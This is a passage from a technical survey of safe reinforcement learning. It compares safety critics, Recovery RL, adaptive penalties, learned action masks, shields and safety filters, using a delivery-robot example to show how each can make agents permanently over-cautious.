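$s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action the agent's policy takes there. Training adjusts the critic to shrink the difference between the two sides on recorded steps, so high estimates of danger spread backwards from each failure to the steps that led to it. If the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, $Q$ is the probability of ever failing. A smaller value gives less weight to distant failures.

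The agent then sets a threshold $\epsilon$ and rejects any action with $Q(s,a) > \epsilon$. Suppose the delivery robot's winter falls all happen at one icy corner, where it falls 30% of the time. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.65$, the estimate is 0.195 at the corner, 0.127 one step earlier and 0.082 two steps earlier. A threshold of 0.1 stops the robot within two steps of a possible fall. With $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.95$, the same threshold stops it up to 21 steps away.

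The agent may still have plenty of room to turn back at some of those 21 steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues saw this problem when they plotted their critic on simple navigation tasks. A larger discount factor gave earlier warning of obstacles, but one that was too large spread high estimates of danger so widely that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead uses an explicit horizon, with a critic that predicts the chance of staying safe for the next $H$ steps.

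A threshold on single actions can also be stricter than the owner's budget. In winter, the robot's budget allows one short trip in six, but a threshold of 0.05 on the chance of a fall rules out every short trip, however accurate the critic is.

### Conservative Safety Critics

A critic that has seen few failures may badly underestimate the danger of an unfamiliar action. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train theirs to overestimate it. For a given state, the critic minimises

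$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\beta}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

where $\beta$ is the distribution of recorded actions, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the target from the Bellman equation. The last term makes the estimates accurate. The first raises them for actions that the policy favours and lowers them for actions already in the data. If the critic can store a separate number for every action, the minimum is at

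$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

The extra caution thus applies to changes in behaviour. Suppose 1% of the robot's recorded trips used the short route, and its policy now proposes that route 10% of the time. The ratio is 10, so the critic adds $9\alpha$ to its estimate. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it estimates the summer risk at 0.46, when the true risk is 0.01. The addition would disappear if the robot took the short route as often as its policy proposed it, but an estimate of 0.46 keeps the robot from taking it that often. Mani and colleagues describe a related problem, in which heavy penalties for early violations leave an agent stuck with a poor policy.

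The overestimates also tighten the limit on the policy. Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap the chance of failure per episode at $\chi$ and prove that, if the critic overestimates by $\Delta$ on average, the effective limit in each policy update is

$$\chi + \zeta - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\zeta$ is a sampling error that shrinks with more data. The division by $1-\gamma$ makes small overestimates expensive. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and the paper's limit of $\chi = 0.03$, an average overestimate of 0.0003 uses up the entire allowance, apart from the sampling error. A larger one demands a negative chance of failure.

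During training the agent also filters its actions, with the threshold

$$\epsilon = (1-\gamma)\,(\chi - F)$$

where $F$ is the average number of failures per episode in the previous round. Fewer failures loosen the threshold and more failures tighten it, so in principle the filter can recover from a bad spell. In practice, the agent samples 100 candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger among those below the threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimate overall. Read literally, both rules pick the safest-looking of the 100 candidates, so the threshold makes no difference.

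This could make an agent very conservative when its options differ sharply. If the robot's policy proposed the long route only 5% of the time, a set of 100 samples would still include it 99.4% of the time, so the robot would almost always take it, even in July. The effect is probably milder in robot control, where the samples are often small variations on one movement.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, including navigating around traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, while earning similar or higher reward. CPO also reached almost zero failures, but took longer. A stricter $\chi$ led to fewer failures but slower learning. Quite a few failures still occurred early on, even at $\chi = 0$, because the critic was still inaccurate and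 had only failures to learn from.

One of the paper's guarantees also requires growing caution. Total failures grow more slowly than the number of steps if the limit $\chi$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{t}$. With a limit of exactly $1/\sqrt{t}$ per trip, the robot could always take the short route in summer until $t = 10{,}000$. By $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the limit would be 0.001, allowing the short route on only one trip in ten. The constraint itself, rather than over-conservatism, causes this loss of reward.

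### Recovery RL

Recovery RL trains a task policy only to maximize reward and a recovery policy only to minimize the critic's estimate of danger. Whenever the estimate for the task policy's proposed action exceeds the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. The task policy's training therefore doesn't have to balance reward against harm, and designers can use any standard algorithm for it.

Before the agent acts, the critic and the recovery policy start learning from recorded examples of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that a person could produce these examples carefully, for instance by gently tipping over a glass so that the robot does not have to smash one. In a task where a robot lifts a block without toppling its neighbours, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good performance. Leaving out this initial training hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and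 recovery policy afterwards.

An agent with a recovery policy can remain safe but make no progress on its task. Suppose the task policy keeps proposing to move toward the icy corner and the recovery policy keeps turning the robot round. If the training data record only the turn, the task policy cannot learn that its own proposal led to the turn. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action alongside the result of the recovery action. When the researchers removed this step, the agent rarely completed its task.

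Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its total successes divided by its total violations, after adding one to both totals. Recovery RL scored 2 to 80 times higher than the next best method across six simulated tasks, and 12 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to reach a target while avoiding a forbidden zone. Each result comes from three random seeds.

However, the ratio is a poor test for over-conservatism, because an agent with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, while one with 200 successes and 20 violations scores 9.6. The separate counts are more reassuring. Recovery RL had about as many successes as the next best method, or more, on every simulated task except one, where the robot also had to avoid a moving arm.

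### Whose safety the critic measures

In the Bellman equation, a policy chooses the next action $a'$, and the choice of policy affects how cautious the agent is. The conservative critic estimates danger as if the task policy will continue unaided. Recovery RL trains its critic on the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, including any rescue by the recovery policy.

Suppose the robot can still turn back at the icy corner, and that turning back causes a fall 2% of the time. Let $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ be 1 and the threshold be 0.05. If the critic's estimate is based on a clumsy task policy continuing round the corner, the first step onto the short route has an estimated danger of 0.3, so the robot never takes it. If the estimate accounts for the recovery policy, it is 0.02, so the robot can walk as far as the corner, where the recovery policy takes over.

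That extra access can help the robot notice that conditions have changed. If it has a camera that can tell ice from dry ground, it could reach the corner in July and see that it is in a different state, where the old estimate need not apply. Without such a camera, it would walk to the corner and turn back every day.

Counting on the recovery policy is also risky, because it may fail. In the two block-lifting tasks, between 83% and 99% of Recovery RL's violations happened while the recovery policy was active, so either it could not prevent the failure or the critic had activated it too late. In a maze that the agent navigated from images, over 80% of violations happened while the recovery policy was inactive, which suggests that the critic missed the danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues did not test the choice of policy in the critic separately, so their results do not show how much it contributed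 to Recovery RL's advantage.

### Tuning the penalty by observed cost

An agent can also compare its real costs with its budget and adjust its pessimism accordingly. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this in a method called CAP. The agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions, then plans inside that model with an inflated cost:

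$$c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a)$$

The term $u(s,a)$ measures the model's uncertainty. In small environments it is $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$. The weight $\kappa$ sets how much the uncertainty counts.

Ma and colleagues first derive a penalty large enough to guarantee, with high probability, that every policy during training is safe. For example, a grid might have 100 states and four actions, with a maximum cost of 1 per step, $\gamma = 0.99$ and 95% confidence. After the agent had tried one action in one state about 13,000 times, the penalty on that action could still be 9.9, almost ten times the largest real cost. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this penalty can be so conservative that no policy satisfies the constraint.

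CAP therefore adjusts $\kappa$ after each episode:

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\big)$$

The rule has the same form as the standard Lagrange multiplier update and shares its weaknesses, so the agent's pessimism decreases slowly when the budget is tight and does not decrease at all when the budget is zero.

More data also reduce the penalty, even if $\kappa$ stays the same. Suppose the robot has correctly estimated the summer risk as 0.01 from 25 short trips, and $\kappa = 1$. The inflated cost of a short trip is $0.01 + 1/\sqrt{25} = 0.21$, so the budget allows the short route on 24% of trips. After 100 short trips, the inflated cost falls to 0.11 and the share rises to 45%.

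CAP can remove only the caution it added, because $\kappa$ cannot go below zero. Suppose instead that the robot's data come from 300 winter trips on the short route, with 90 falls. Its model gives the route a 30% risk, and the large number of trips makes that estimate look certain. In July, with $\kappa = 0$, the robot still takes the short route on only one trip in six. Another 300 trips on that route with three falls would lower the pooled estimate to 15.5%, still far above the real July risk of 1%. The robot would have to discard old data or give them less weight.

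Ma and colleagues report that CAP had no violations during training in small grid worlds and learned near-optimal policies. On larger tasks, including some with images as input, CAP needed less real experience and had fewer unsafe episodes than methods without a learned model.

### Concentrating caution where the critic is uncertain

A conservative critic can make the whole environment look dangerous, which gives the policy little guidance about where the real hazards are. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2025), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, try to avoid this with the Uncertain Safety Critic (USC), which adds most of its pessimism where the critic is uncertain and the predicted cost is high. The weight on the pessimistic term is

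$$w(s,a) = \log\big(1+u(s,a)\big) \times \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if the predicted cost is above average} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $u$ measures how much the critic's parameters would shift if that data point changed slightly. A familiar, low-cost action with $u = 0.1$ gets a weight of 0.095, while an unfamiliar, high-cost one with $u = 3$ gets 2.77, about 29 times as much. Minimising the loss function printed in the paper would lower the estimates for randomly drawn actions, which does not quite match the researchers' description. Their released code may be a better guide to the method.

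Bethell and colleagues recognise that this weighting does not reduce the uncertainty, so rarely visited regions could stay "permanently over-penalised". They therefore add a refinement step that moves the estimates for the most uncertain data points towards the costs of nearby points, giving closer neighbours more weight. If a harmless neighbour is 1 unit away and a neighbour with a cost of 1 is 3 units away, the new target is 0.25. A limit on the size of each update reduces the damage from a bad target. But these targets contain no new observations, and a small patch of ice between two clear stretches would get a target near zero.

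The researchers compared USC with other methods on six simulated tasks. The table shows results from ten runs after training on two tasks in which a car must press the correct button while avoiding hazards. The budget was 5 in both. Each cell gives average reward, average cost and the percentage of runs that completed the task.

| | Car Button 1 | Car Button 2 |
|---|---|---|
| USC | 6.41 / 15.9 / 100% | 8.51 / 13.6 / 100% |
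| Conservative critic | 3.96 / 7.9 / 70% | 6.33 / 14.1 / 80% |
| Ordinary safety critic | 2.63 / 0 / 50% | 0.11 / 0 / 0% |
| Lagrangian with PID control | 0.07 / 0 / 0% | 0.07 / 0 / 0% |
| CPO | 6.22 / 43.7 / 100% | 7.73 / 47.3 / 100% |
| No constraint | 5.36 / 71.4 / 90% | 9.09 / 31.3 / 100% |

The PID agent was clearly over-conservative on Car Button 1. It never completed the task, while the agent with an ordinary safety critic completed it in half its runs at the same cost of zero. On Car Button 2, no method completed the task within the budget, so the results cannot show whether the failures came from over-conservatism or from the constraint itself.

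USC's best result against the conservative critic is also on Car Button 2, where it earned 34% more reward at about the same cost. This evidence is weak because results varied widely between the ten runs. On Car Button 1, USC earned more reward but at twice the cost. Its costs were much lower than CPO's on both tasks, but they still exceeded the budget roughly threefold, so USC did not solve the constrained problem.

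Bethell and colleagues emphasize that USC cut safety violations by about 40%, but this figure compares its training costs with those of an agent that ignores safety. Compared with the conservative critic, USC's training cost was 8% higher on Car Button 1 and 3% lower on Car Button 2. The evidence that USC locates hazards more precisely is stronger. On a navigation task with 20 hazards, the error in the slope of its predicted costs was 0.10, compared with 0.58 for the ordinary critic and 1.95 for the conservative one.

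The refinement step was meant to free the agent from needless penalties, but its most consistent effect was to make the agent safer. Adding it lowered the average training cost on all six tasks. Reward barely changed on four of them, rose on one and fell on the other.

Pessimism can also go into the policy update. *SHAPO* (2026) makes each update more cautious where the policy's parameters are uncertain. Its experiments suggest that this matters more for safe exploration than making the same change to the critic.

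### Masks learned from catastrophes

The simplest way to learn from a catastrophe is never to repeat the action that caused it. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (Shperberg, Liu and Stone, 2022) describes an agent that stores each catastrophic action in a table, along with the state in which it took the action. When the agent returns to that state, a mask sets the stored action's probability to zero and scales up the probabilities of the other actions. The mask needs no model of the environment, unlike the model-based shields in the next section.

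Several agents can share one table, so that when one makes a mistake, all of them learn to avoid it. In a toy environment, the method produced fewer catastrophic actions and higher returns than standard PPO and several safe reinforcement learning methods. Its advantage was greatest when agents shared their experience or faced a series of related tasks.

The method never removes an action from the mask on the grounds that the action has become safe. Shperberg and colleagues describe the table as "monotonically growing", and they suggest deleting rarely encountered entries only to save memory. This permanence is correct in their formal setting because the same state-action pairs are catastrophic in every task, so a dangerous action never becomes safe. The agent also receives a reliable label for each action it takes.

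It works poorly for hazards that depend on chance or season. If the owner labelled every fall as catastrophic, one fall in January would close the short route permanently. Even a robot that worked only in summer would have a 63% chance of losing the route within 100 trips. If the robots shared a table, one robot's fall would close the route for the whole fleet. Deleting rarely encountered entries would not reopen it, because the robots pass the fork on every trip. The owner could add temperature to the robot's description of its state, so that a fall in January would block the short route only in freezing weather.

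## Shields and safety filters that block actions

The mask that Shperberg and colleagues describe has to record a catastrophe before it can prevent a repeat. A shield can block a dangerous action that no agent has ever tried, because it uses a model of the environment and a written rule about what must not happen. The designer supplies both in advance, so the shield works from the first step of training. But a standard shield does not loosen as the agent gains experience. If the model overestimates a danger, the shield keeps blocking safe actions until someone replaces the model.

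### Building a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the construction with a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out whether it is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds. The agent controls the valve and tries to save heating energy, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level.

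The designer first writes the safety rules as a specification in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. The rule against overflowing is $G(\text{level} < 100)$, where $G$ means "always". An algorithm turns the specification into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that tracks events and enters an error state as soon as they break a rule.

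The designer also supplies an abstraction, a coarse model of what the environment might do next. It contains no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, such as the heating bill. It must include everything the real environment can do, but may also include things that never happen.

The algorithm then combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. Each turn, the environment picks the next observation, then the agent picks an action. The agent loses if it ever breaks the specification. The environment can make any move the abstraction allows, so the agent must always be ready for the worst one.

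The winning region is the set of game states from which the agent can avoid losing forever. The algorithm finds it by elimination. It starts with the set $W_0$ of all states that do not already break a rule, then repeatedly computes

$$W_{k+1} = \{\, g \in W_k : \text{for every observation } l \text{ there is an action } a \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in W_k \,\}$$

where $\delta(g,l,a)$ is the next game state. When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the winning region $W$. The shield permits an action exactly when it leads to a state in $W$.

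In the tank, a level of 98 litres is a losing position if the valve must stay open for one more second, because the level could reach 100. A level of 96 is therefore also losing if the valve must stay open for two more seconds, so the shield must not let the agent open the valve at 94. Alshiekh and colleagues' shield stops the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres. When the level drops too low, the shield forces the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

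Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields interfere as little as possible relative to the abstraction, meaning that a shield blocks an action only if it would be dangerous in some environment that fits the abstraction. The real environment may be much safer. If the owner replaced the tank's inlet with one that never delivers more than 1 litre a second, the agent could safely open the valve at up to 96 litres, but the old shield would still stop it at 93.

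For the delivery robot, the abstraction would record only that the short route can end in a fall. The environment player can then choose a fall every time, so the shield closes the route in every season. Closing it is correct under a "never fall" rule but over-conservative under the budget of 0.05 falls per trip.

How an outdated abstraction fails also depends on the direction of the change. Melting ice does not contradict a model in which falls are merely possible, so the shield stays as strict as before. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, prove more generally that a shield that only has to avoid bad states remains valid when its model includes events that can no longer happen. Checking for violations will therefore never reveal that such a shield has become too strict.

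A shield no longer guarantees safety if the environment becomes worse than the abstraction allows. Alshiekh and colleagues count any departure from the abstraction as a win for the agent, since the shield only has to work in environments that match its model. A shield built this way permits every action once it has observed such a departure.

### Blocking before or after the agent chooses

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the agent propose any action but replaces unsafe ones. A post-posed shield also works with a policy that can no longer learn, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

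When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learning algorithm still needs a reward for the action the agent proposed. It can assign a penalty, which teaches the agent to stop proposing that action, or it can assign the reward the replacement earned. In the second case, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions forever, which is harmless as long as the shield stays on.

Penalties can make the agent too cautious. In one of Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to visit two regions of a 15-by-9 grid without hitting the walls or another moving robot. The agent could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. Only the agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Agents that proposed a single action, or that received penalties, settled on worse paths.

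The choice also affects how quickly an agent benefits from a better shield. Suppose a post-posed shield replaces the delivery robot's short trips with long ones all winter, and the owner installs a more permissive shield in July. If each proposal of the short route earned the replacement's reward of 6, the robot has no reason to prefer either route. It will probably propose the short route again soon and receive the new reward of 10. If each proposal earned a penalty, the robot has learned not to propose the short route, and the new shield makes no difference until the robot proposes it while exploring.

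In most of the original experiments, shielded agents learned faster than unshielded ones and did at least as well. In a driving task, the unshielded agent was still crashing into walls at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, shielding did not change the agent's performance. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs an approximate model of the dangers.

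### Shields that tolerate some risk

A shield that plans for the worst case can leave the agent with nothing to do, because in many environments every action carries some risk. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore build shields from models that include probabilities. For each action $a$ in state $s$, a program called a model checker computes $\text{val}_s(a)$, the lowest achievable probability of a violation after taking $a$. The shield permits $a$ if

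$$\delta \cdot \text{val}_s(a) \;\le\; \min_{a'} \text{val}_s(a')$$

The parameter $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1, the shield permits only the safest actions. At 0.5, it permits actions with up to twice the lowest available risk, and at 0 it blocks nothing.

Because the threshold is relative, the safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action available. A fixed limit, such as "at most 5% risk", can block every action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) handles this by falling back on the safest action whenever none meets the fixed limit.

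The relative rule is too strict when one option is perfectly safe. The delivery robot never falls on the long route, so the right-hand side is zero, and any $\delta$ above zero blocks the short route. An accurate summer model would not help, because the short route's 1% risk of falling would still be above zero.

Suppose instead that the long route carries a 0.2% risk and $\delta = 0.1$, so the shield permits risks of up to 2%. The short route's risk is 1% in the summer data and 30% in the winter data, so a shield built from summer data would allow it, while one built from winter data would block it, even in July. Jansen and colleagues store the shield as a lookup table, so its entries stay the same however many warm days follow.

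They do suggest iterative weakening for shields that are too strict. The shield lowers $\delta$ when the agent stops making progress and restores the old value when progress resumes. This would suit a robot stuck in a corner, but the delivery robot completes every trip by the long route, so a monitor that counts deliveries would not detect a problem. With the winter table, $\delta$ would have to fall to about 0.0067 to open the short route. The shield would then allow up to 150 times the lowest available risk everywhere, including in places where the danger is real.

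The risk estimates are also optimistic because each one assumes the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step onwards. An agent that uses up the tolerance at every decision can therefore run a much higher total risk than any single estimate. Jansen and colleagues considered assuming the worst later choices instead, but this could restrict the agent too much or leave it with no permitted action.

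They tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, where being caught by a ghost counts as a violation. The shield used a ten-step lookahead. The table gives averages over 300 training episodes.

| Maze and ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7, one ghost | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6, two ghosts | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
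| 17×10, three ghosts | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27×25, four ghosts | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Here the shield greatly increased reward, since an agent that keeps getting caught learns little about collecting dots. The win rates also show the limit of looking ten steps ahead. With three or four ghosts, the agent often survived longer but still ended up surrounded.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation. The shield for the largest maze took about six hours to compute, even though Jansen and colleagues had cut the model from roughly $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$ by leaving out everything irrelevant to safety. Coarser models can save more time, but Könighofer and colleagues warn that they may make the shield too restrictive. Their alternative computes the shield while the agent is running, and only for the states the agent could reach soon. In a two-player version of the game Snake,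 looking 17 steps ahead never took more than a second. Computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the method suits agents that can wait between decisions.

### Safety filters for continuous systems

Shields usually work on models with finitely many states. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* uses the term "safety filter" for methods that work directly on the original states, such as positions and speeds. As in the safety game, the aim is to keep the system inside a set of states from which it can always remain safe. The three main kinds of filter differ in how they find that set and how they check an action.

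A control barrier function $h$ is positive inside a known safe set and zero on its boundary. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the agent's proposal that satisfies a condition such as

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s_t)$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. If $h$ is the distance to a wall and $\alpha = 0.2$, a robot 10 metres away may move 2 metres closer in the next step and 1.6 metres in the one after. The robot therefore slows down smoothly, but a small $\alpha$ slows it long before it has to brake. The known safe set may also be much smaller than the largest one, and the robot then has to stay out of places where it would be perfectly safe.

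Before accepting an action, a predictive safety filter simulates it, followed by a fallback such as braking, and checks whether the system reaches a state known to be safe within a fixed number of steps. Some versions search for the best fallback instead of testing a fixed one. The result depends on the quality of the fallback and the number of steps. If a robot needs five steps to stop from a given speed and the filter simulates only three, the filter will reject that speed even on an empty road.

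Reachability filters compute the largest possible safe set. Let $g(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which turns negative when the system has failed. For a system without randomness, the filter solves

$$V(s) = \min\big(g(s),\; \max_a V(s')\big)$$

where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The states with $V(s) \ge 0$ form the largest safe set, so the filter has to intervene only when an action would leave it. According to Oh and colleagues, exact solutions do not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but without a guarantee that the estimate is right.

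### What blocking costs the agent

Carr and colleagues found a case in which a shield stopped the agent from reaching its goal. In their Refuel task, a rover crosses a small grid with a limited battery and only a noisy reading of its position and charge. When the rover is about to go too far from a charging station, the shield makes it turn back and recharge. The rover may need several attempts before its movements happen to go well enough to reach the goal. When episodes were very short, the shielded agent never reached the goal. An unshielded agent risked running out of charge and often arrived in under 13 steps.

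The unshielded agent broke the safety rule to reach the goal quickly, so its higher reward does not show that the shield was too strict. There may be no safe policy that reaches the goal as quickly, in which case the constraint itself accounts for the lost reward. The problem faded with longer episodes, and the shielded agent then converged towards the best policy.

In another of Carr and colleagues' tasks, the agent without a shield was the over-cautious one. It had to cross a grid while avoiding patrolling robots, and it lost 1,000 points if they caught it. It learned to stay in a corner the patrols could not reach and scored about −100, when the best possible score was 991. A large penalty can therefore produce more caution than a hard rule, because the agent must learn for itself where the penalty applies.

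A more serious problem appears when someone removes the shield. Carr and colleagues trained agents on six tasks, over 5,000 episodes, and counted the violations. In two of the settings, they switched the shield off partway through training, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often.

| Setting | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
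| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden switch-off | 1,867 | 502 |
| Gradual switch-off | 27 | 5 |

The agents that abruptly lost their shield had relied on it. They still did better than agents that never had one, probably because they had already learned to reach the goal. Switching the shield off gradually worked far better. The agent occasionally took an unsafe action and received the penalty, while the shield still prevented most accidents.

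Könighofer and colleagues report a worse result from Snake, where policies learned under a shield behaved less safely in most of their experiments than policies learned without one. An agent that never executes an unsafe action never receives the penalty for it, so the action can look as good as any other. They tried to fix this by giving some agents a penalty of 100 points for every blocked action, but most of the resulting policies were still less safe. One likely reason is that these agents had learned only about single unsafe moves from safe positions and had no practice at getting out of dangerous ones.

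Könighofer and colleagues conclude that an agent trained with a shield still needs the shield after training. With the shield on, a simpler version of their agent won 96 of 100 games, while an agent that trained and played without one won 54. This is compatible with Carr and colleagues' study, because their agents kept training after the shield began to disappear.

This dependence helps with the problem of permanent conservatism. If the caution is in the shield and the agent has received no penalties for its proposals, the owner can remove the caution by correcting the shield. But a mistake in the correction also removes most of the protection.

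Replacement actions can also cause losses. Many predictive filters switch to a fixed backup controller whenever they reject a proposal, and that controller does not take the task into account. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield interferes less if it lets the agent choose among all the safe actions. Oh and colleagues describe "chattering", in which an agent unaware of its filter keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them. A robot might repeatedly inch towards an obstacle and brake instead of driving round it.

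*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding* (2024) replaces the fixed backup controller with a planner that searches for a safe recovery that also makes progress on the task. The planner looks only a few steps ahead and uses the agent's own value estimates to judge what happens afterwards. The agent learns from the recoveries, so it needs fewer of them as training goes on. The reward lost through recoveries provably shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, because discounting reduces the effect of errors about what happens after the plan ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, rewards 10 steps away have a weight of 0.35, and rewards 30 steps away have a weight of 0.04.

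A better planner chooses well among the actions the filter allows, but it cannot add to them. If the filter's model still includes the January ice, even a better planner will send the delivery robot along the long route.

### A proof that a perfect filter costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues prove that an ideal filter can override an agent's actions without hurting its learning or limiting what it can eventually achieve, contrary to what critics of filtering often assume. They require the agent to stay out of a set of failure states with probability one.

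Call a set of states controlled-invariant if, from every state in it, the agent has an action that is certain to keep it inside. Let $\Omega^*$ be the largest such set that contains no failures, and let $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$ be the actions that are certain to keep the agent in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ takes a state and a proposed action and returns the action to execute. It must satisfy two conditions at every state in $\Omega^*$:

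$$\phi(s,a) \in A_{\text{safe}}(s) \ \text{ for every } a, \qquad \phi(s,a) = a \ \text{ whenever } a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

The filter therefore blocks every unsafe action and leaves safe ones unchanged. Oh and colleagues treat the filter as part of the environment. The agent proposes $a$, the environment responds to $\phi(s,a)$, and the agent learns as if it had taken $a$.

The theorem has three parts. The agent never leaves $\Omega^*$, whatever its algorithm and however bad its policy. Any algorithm that converges in ordinary environments with fixed dynamics and bounded rewards also converges in the filtered one. If the learned policy's value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible in the filtered environment, running that policy through the same filter gives a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy.

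The safety claim follows from the definition of the filter, and the convergence claim holds because the filtered environment is itself an ordinary MDP. The proof of the third claim, which is in the extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025), compares two Bellman equations for the value of a state. In the filtered environment, the agent maximises over all proposals. In the constrained problem, it maximises over safe actions only. For any estimate $V$ of future value,

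$$\max_{a \in A}\Big[r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big] \;=\; \max_{a \in A_{\text{safe}}(s)}\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,V(s')\Big]$$

where the next state $s'$ follows the action actually executed. The two sides are equal because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. Each equation has only one solution, so the best value in the filtered environment equals the best value of any safe policy. The learned policy also earns the same reward in both problems, since the filter turns each of its proposals into the same executed action. Any shortfall from the optimum therefore carries over unchanged.

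The theorem uses the best safe policy as its point of comparison, so it shows only that a perfect filter causes no over-conservatism once training has converged. It does not measure how much performance is lost to the constraint itself. Under a rule of "never fall", even a perfect filter would keep the delivery robot on the long route all year. Oh and colleagues therefore go further than their proof when they claim to have corrected the misconception that enforcing safety always limits performance.

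### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested the theory with a simulated car on two tasks. In one, the car drove to a goal while avoiding four pillars and a surrounding wall. In the other, it earned reward for driving fast around a circle without crossing a wall. All agents except CPO learned with soft actor-critic (SAC). One version of SAC ran without a filter, and its episodes ended at the first violation.

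The study compared two filters, both based on a neural network that had learned to keep the car safe. The value-based filter relied on the network's estimate of whether a state was safe. The rollout-based filter simulated up to 100 steps of the learned fallback and accepted a proposed action only if the car could stop.

With the rollout-based filter, the car had no violations in five runs of 100,000 steps on the goal task and five runs of 150,000 steps on the circle task, a total of 1.25 million steps. The value-based filter allowed some violations, but fewer than either unfiltered method.

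Filtering did not reduce the final reward. On the goal task, both filtered agents ended with about the same return as unfiltered SAC. CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only after longer training. On the circle task, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned faster and earned clearly higher returns than agents trained with any other method. The researchers suggest that the filter kept the car from wasting time on crashes, which are common when it drives fast near a wall.

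These results support the theorem, but the count of zero violations leaves out the earlier training of the network behind the filters. That network trained for 2 million steps before the car began either task, 20 times the length of a run on the goal task, and it could hardly have learned where failures begin without seeing some. The approach suits a robot with an accurate simulator in which crashes do no harm. The rollout-based filter also simulated the future at every step, and in a benchmark that simulation can match the real environment exactly.

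The comparison with CPO is also less informative than the comparison with SAC. CPO is a different learning algorithm and ran with a smaller network, so part of its slowness may be unrelated to filtering.

### When the theorem's assumptions fail

Oh and colleagues assume that the dynamics never change, that every episode starts inside $\Omega^*$ and that a perfect filter exists.

Suppose the dynamics become safer, but the owner keeps the old filter, which now permits only a set $B(s)$ smaller than the true $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. The proof still holds with $B(s)$ in place of $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$, but it now shows that the agent converges to the best policy the outdated filter permits. If the ice melts completely and the short route becomes perfectly safe, a robot with a winter filter will converge to a reward of 6 per trip, when the best safe policy earns 10. More training won't close this gap,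 so the proof that a perfect filter doesn't cause over-conservatism also shows that an overly strict filter makes it permanent.

The loss depends on which actions the filter blocks. If the filter always permits at least one of the best safe actions, the agent loses nothing, even if the filter blocks other safe actions. Otherwise, let $\Delta$ be the most that the agent can lose by having to choose from the permitted set $B(s)$ once and acting optimally afterwards. The total discounted loss is then at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a loss of up to 0.1 at each step could add up to a total of 10.

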